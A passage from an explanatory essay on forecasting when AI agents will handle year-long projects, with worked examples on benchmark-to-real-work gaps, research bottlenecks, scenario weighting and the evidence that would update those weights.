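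The rate gap matters less when the target is close. If the target were 64 hours, one doubling above the benchmark horizon, the level gap would still add 18 months, but the rate gap alone would add only about five months. Forecasters should therefore concentrate on measuring the level gap when predicting what agents will do next year, but they need to know the rate when asking about year-long projects. Naam points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. Those would take about two years at the benchmark's pace, but about five at the slower one.

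### How much a benchmark gain implies

Using the nine-month doubling time amounts to assuming that each doubling of the benchmark horizon brings 0.4 of a doubling in real work. Ideally, researchers would estimate this carry-over by testing many successive models on both checkable tasks and tasks that require judgement, and comparing the gains. Nobody has enough data of this kind, but an example shows how much a forecaster could learn from it.

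Suppose the gains in judgement have a correlation of 0.5 with the gains on the benchmark. A new model arrives whose benchmark gain is two standard deviations above the average gain. The best estimate of its gain in judgement is 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average. The remaining spread around that estimate is

√(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 standard deviations

If the gains follow a bell curve, there is about a 12% chance that the model's judgement also improved by at least two standard deviations more than average, and an equal chance that it improved by less than average.

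Before the benchmark result, the spread was 1. So a very large benchmark gain should raise the estimate of judgement a good deal but reduce the uncertainty by only 13%. Halving the uncertainty would require a correlation of 0.87. Forecasters can easily raise the estimate and forget that most of the uncertainty remains.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gains. One standard deviation might be a huge improvement on the benchmark but a barely noticeable one in judgement, so the forecaster still needs to estimate the carry-over. Lowering that estimate delays the forecast date by more than raising it by the same amount brings the date forward. With the 32-fold level gap, a carry-over of 0.4 gives 99 months, while 0.6 gives 66 and 0.2 gives 198.

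### Bottlenecks

Agents can affect the forecast before they can finish year-long projects alone. If they speed up AI research, the remaining doublings will take less time. How much they speed it up depends on which parts of the research they can't do.

Suppose that 20% of research work, such as choosing directions, goes no faster than before, and that the rest goes 12 times faster, the average speed-up Anthropic's staff reported for their own work. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 + 80/12, or about 26.7 hours, so it goes 3.75 times faster overall. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would still take 20 hours, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 5 times.

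At this point, improving AI's judgement helps more than speeding up the other work. If AI also made the slow fifth of the work go twice as fast, the project would take about 16.7 hours and the overall speed-up would rise from 3.75 to 6. Doubling the speed-up on the other work instead, from 12 to 24, would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.3. A forecaster who expects judgement to improve even slowly shouldn't treat the ceiling of 5 as permanent.

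This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but Kwa (2026) gives evidence against a strict bottleneck of this kind. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they would have had no use for more than twice as much code. People can apparently substitute one kind of work for another, perhaps by running five quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run.

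Economists often represent partial substitution with the Cobb–Douglas formula. Here, it gives a speed-up of 12^0.8, or about 7.3, and sets no ceiling on the speed-up. The same facts about the two kinds of work can therefore imply a speed-up anywhere from 3.75 to 7.3, depending on how easily researchers can substitute one kind for the other.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, although some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate is far below eight partly because AI may write longer code for the same function, and because people use agents to build things barely worth having.

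Experiments also need computing power, which does not increase when researchers work faster. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With no extra computing power, the 3.75-fold speed-up in labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, and the 7.3-fold speed-up makes it about three times as fast.

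If progress doubles in speed a year into the forecast, the 40-month wait with only a level gap falls to 26 months, and the 99-month wait with both gaps falls to about 56. Assuming only a doubling could easily be too cautious. Most simulations of Kwa's eight-parameter model, from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

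### Weighting the scenarios

Each of the three views of carry-over described earlier suggests a scenario, and a fourth scenario allows for the possibility that current tests underrate AI's judgement. For now, none of the four includes a speed-up in research.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Central estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair benchmark | Agents are already as good at real work as at benchmark tasks, and weak tests hide it | 22 months | 15% |
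| Steady lag | A constant 32-fold level gap | 40 months | 35% |
| Late catch-up | Real work doubles every 9 months for two years, then every 3.6 months once developers can reward good judgement | 54 months | 20% |
| Widening gap | A 32-fold level gap, with real work doubling every 9 months throughout | 99 months | 30% |

The dates within each scenario are uncertain too. Suppose there is about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is within a factor of 1.5 of the central estimate, with errors equally likely in either direction (a lognormal distribution). To find the chance that agents reach the target by a given date, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's chance by its weight and adds the results. For a forecast that starts in January 2027, the chance of success by the end of 2028 is

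0.15 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.11 + 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.00 ≈ 0.13

| By the end of | Chance that agents have reached the target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% |
| 2028 | 13% |
| 2029 | 31% |
| 2031 | 60% |
| 2036 | 90% |

The median is about 50 months, or early 2031, and the 80% interval runs from late 2028 to around the end of 2036. Averaging the four central estimates would give 58 months, but that single figure doesn't show that the fastest and slowest scenarios are more than six years apart.

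There is no formula for the weights, but a reader who thinks judgement comes almost entirely from pretraining can give more weight to the widening gap and recalculate.

### Why ignorance widens the forecast in both directions

Forecasters who learn that a benchmark leaves out judgement often choose a later date. That is reasonable if they have evidence that judgement lags behind other abilities. The lack of a good test isn't evidence of a lag, because a weak test can also miss an ability that models already have. For example, a poor prompt can hide the ability, or the graders' priorities may differ from those reflected in the model's answers.

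METR (2026) ran into a related problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The study paid developers $50 an hour to do tasks of their own choosing, some without AI. More and more developers did not want to take part on those terms, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The study was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was likely a lower bound.

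In the worked example, leaving out the fair-benchmark scenario and rescaling the other weights would cut the chance of success by the end of 2028 from 13% to 5%. Leaving out the widening gap would cut the chance of a wait longer than ten years from 10% to 1%. Each omission makes the forecast look more precise without adding any evidence.

Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 fell short of the AI 2027 scenario, but the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 was much larger than Lifland and colleagues had expected. Others underestimated it too. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

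For planning, the width of the distribution matters more than its middle. Zvi argues that a plan is inadequate if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Finding what drives the result

The forecaster can change one assumption at a time and see how far the median moves.

| Change to the example | Median wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 50 months |
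| Level gap of 16 instead of 32 | 46 months |
| Benchmark horizon of 16 hours instead of 32 | 55 months |
| 15 points of weight moved from widening gap to steady lag | 43 months |
| 15 points of weight moved from steady lag to widening gap | 61 months |
| AI progress doubles in speed after one year | 33 months |

Halving the level gap or the starting horizon changes the median by only four or five months, though people argue a great deal about both. Changing the chance of a rate gap has a larger effect, and assuming that AI soon speeds up its own development has the largest. Two forecasters who agree about everything that benchmarks measure could still differ by years because of that assumption.

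The ends of the distribution depend on different assumptions from the middle. About two thirds of the chance of success by the end of 2028 comes from the fair-benchmark scenario, and nearly all of the chance that success comes after 2036 is from the widening gap. The evidence that tests underrate current models therefore matters most to someone preparing for a very early arrival.

### Common errors

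A common error is to count the same gap twice. For example, Lifland's old target of ten years on METR's tasks already included a 20-fold allowance for the difficulty of real work. Adding a 32-fold level gap to that target would delay the forecast by another five doublings, which is 18 months at the faster rate and 45 months at the slower one.

Forecasters can also count acceleration twice. The 3.6-month doubling time already reflects whatever help AI gave developers in building the models that METR tested. Dividing it by the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic would count that help again. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A forecaster who attributes all of it to AI and then adds rising spending as a separate factor will predict progress that is too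 fast.

It is also a mistake to treat an unmeasured capability as absent, for example by assuming that AI has no research taste until a benchmark detects some. The reverse mistake is to assume that carry-over is complete because nobody has measured a shortfall. METR found an example of the first mistake when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where the summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automated all of it. Other evidence still led METR to agree that the risk from the model in question was very low.

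People also confuse measures that sound alike. In a survey of engineers and researchers, METR (2026) found that the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The difference is larger in Kwa's analysis of Anthropic. In its simplest version, eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, which makes overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. A forecast that used the eightfold increase in code as the increase in the pace of progress would overstate the speedup by a factor of more than four.

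### Evidence that should shift the weights

Evidence should change the scenarios' weights only if it is more likely in some scenarios than in others. The benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months in all four, so another record on the benchmark should not change the weights. This may help explain why Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Many of the survey questions were about benchmarks, and people can agree about benchmarks while disagreeing about what will follow from them.

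A repeated test on a fixed set of real projects would be far more informative. Over one year, the horizon on those projects should grow about tenfold in the fair-benchmark and steady-lag scenarios, but only about 2.5-fold in the other two. If researchers found eightfold growth, with a standard error of one doubling, that result would be about 3.8 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth.

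| Scenario | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Fair benchmark | 15% | 24% |
| Steady lag | 35% | 55% |
| Late catch-up | 20% | 8% |
| Widening gap | 30% | 13% |

This test would not separate the scenarios within each pair. Researchers need to know how good current agents are at real work to tell a fair benchmark from a steady lag, so they could look for cases where better instructions sharply improve an existing model's judgement. They could watch whether training on one kind of judgement also improves decisions in other fields to tell a late catch-up from a widening gap.

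Forecasters can search for such questions systematically. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which experts build simplified networks of forecasting questions, chosen for how informative their answers would be about AI risk. In a pilot survey using a related approach, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, how likely rapid acceleration would be if AI achieved various hypothetical test results. Writing down these conditional forecasts in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

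The assumption that AI will speed up research needs its own indicators, and spending on agents is a poor one. According to OpenAI, its median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The increase could mean that agents had become much more useful, or that researchers were using them for less valuable work.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this trade breaks even when agents make the remaining 60% of people about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still opinions, but they concern the value of the work rather than its speed. If the median answer rose to 70% a year later, the implied factor would be 3.3, and a forecaster should consider a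 rapid speed-up in research more likely.
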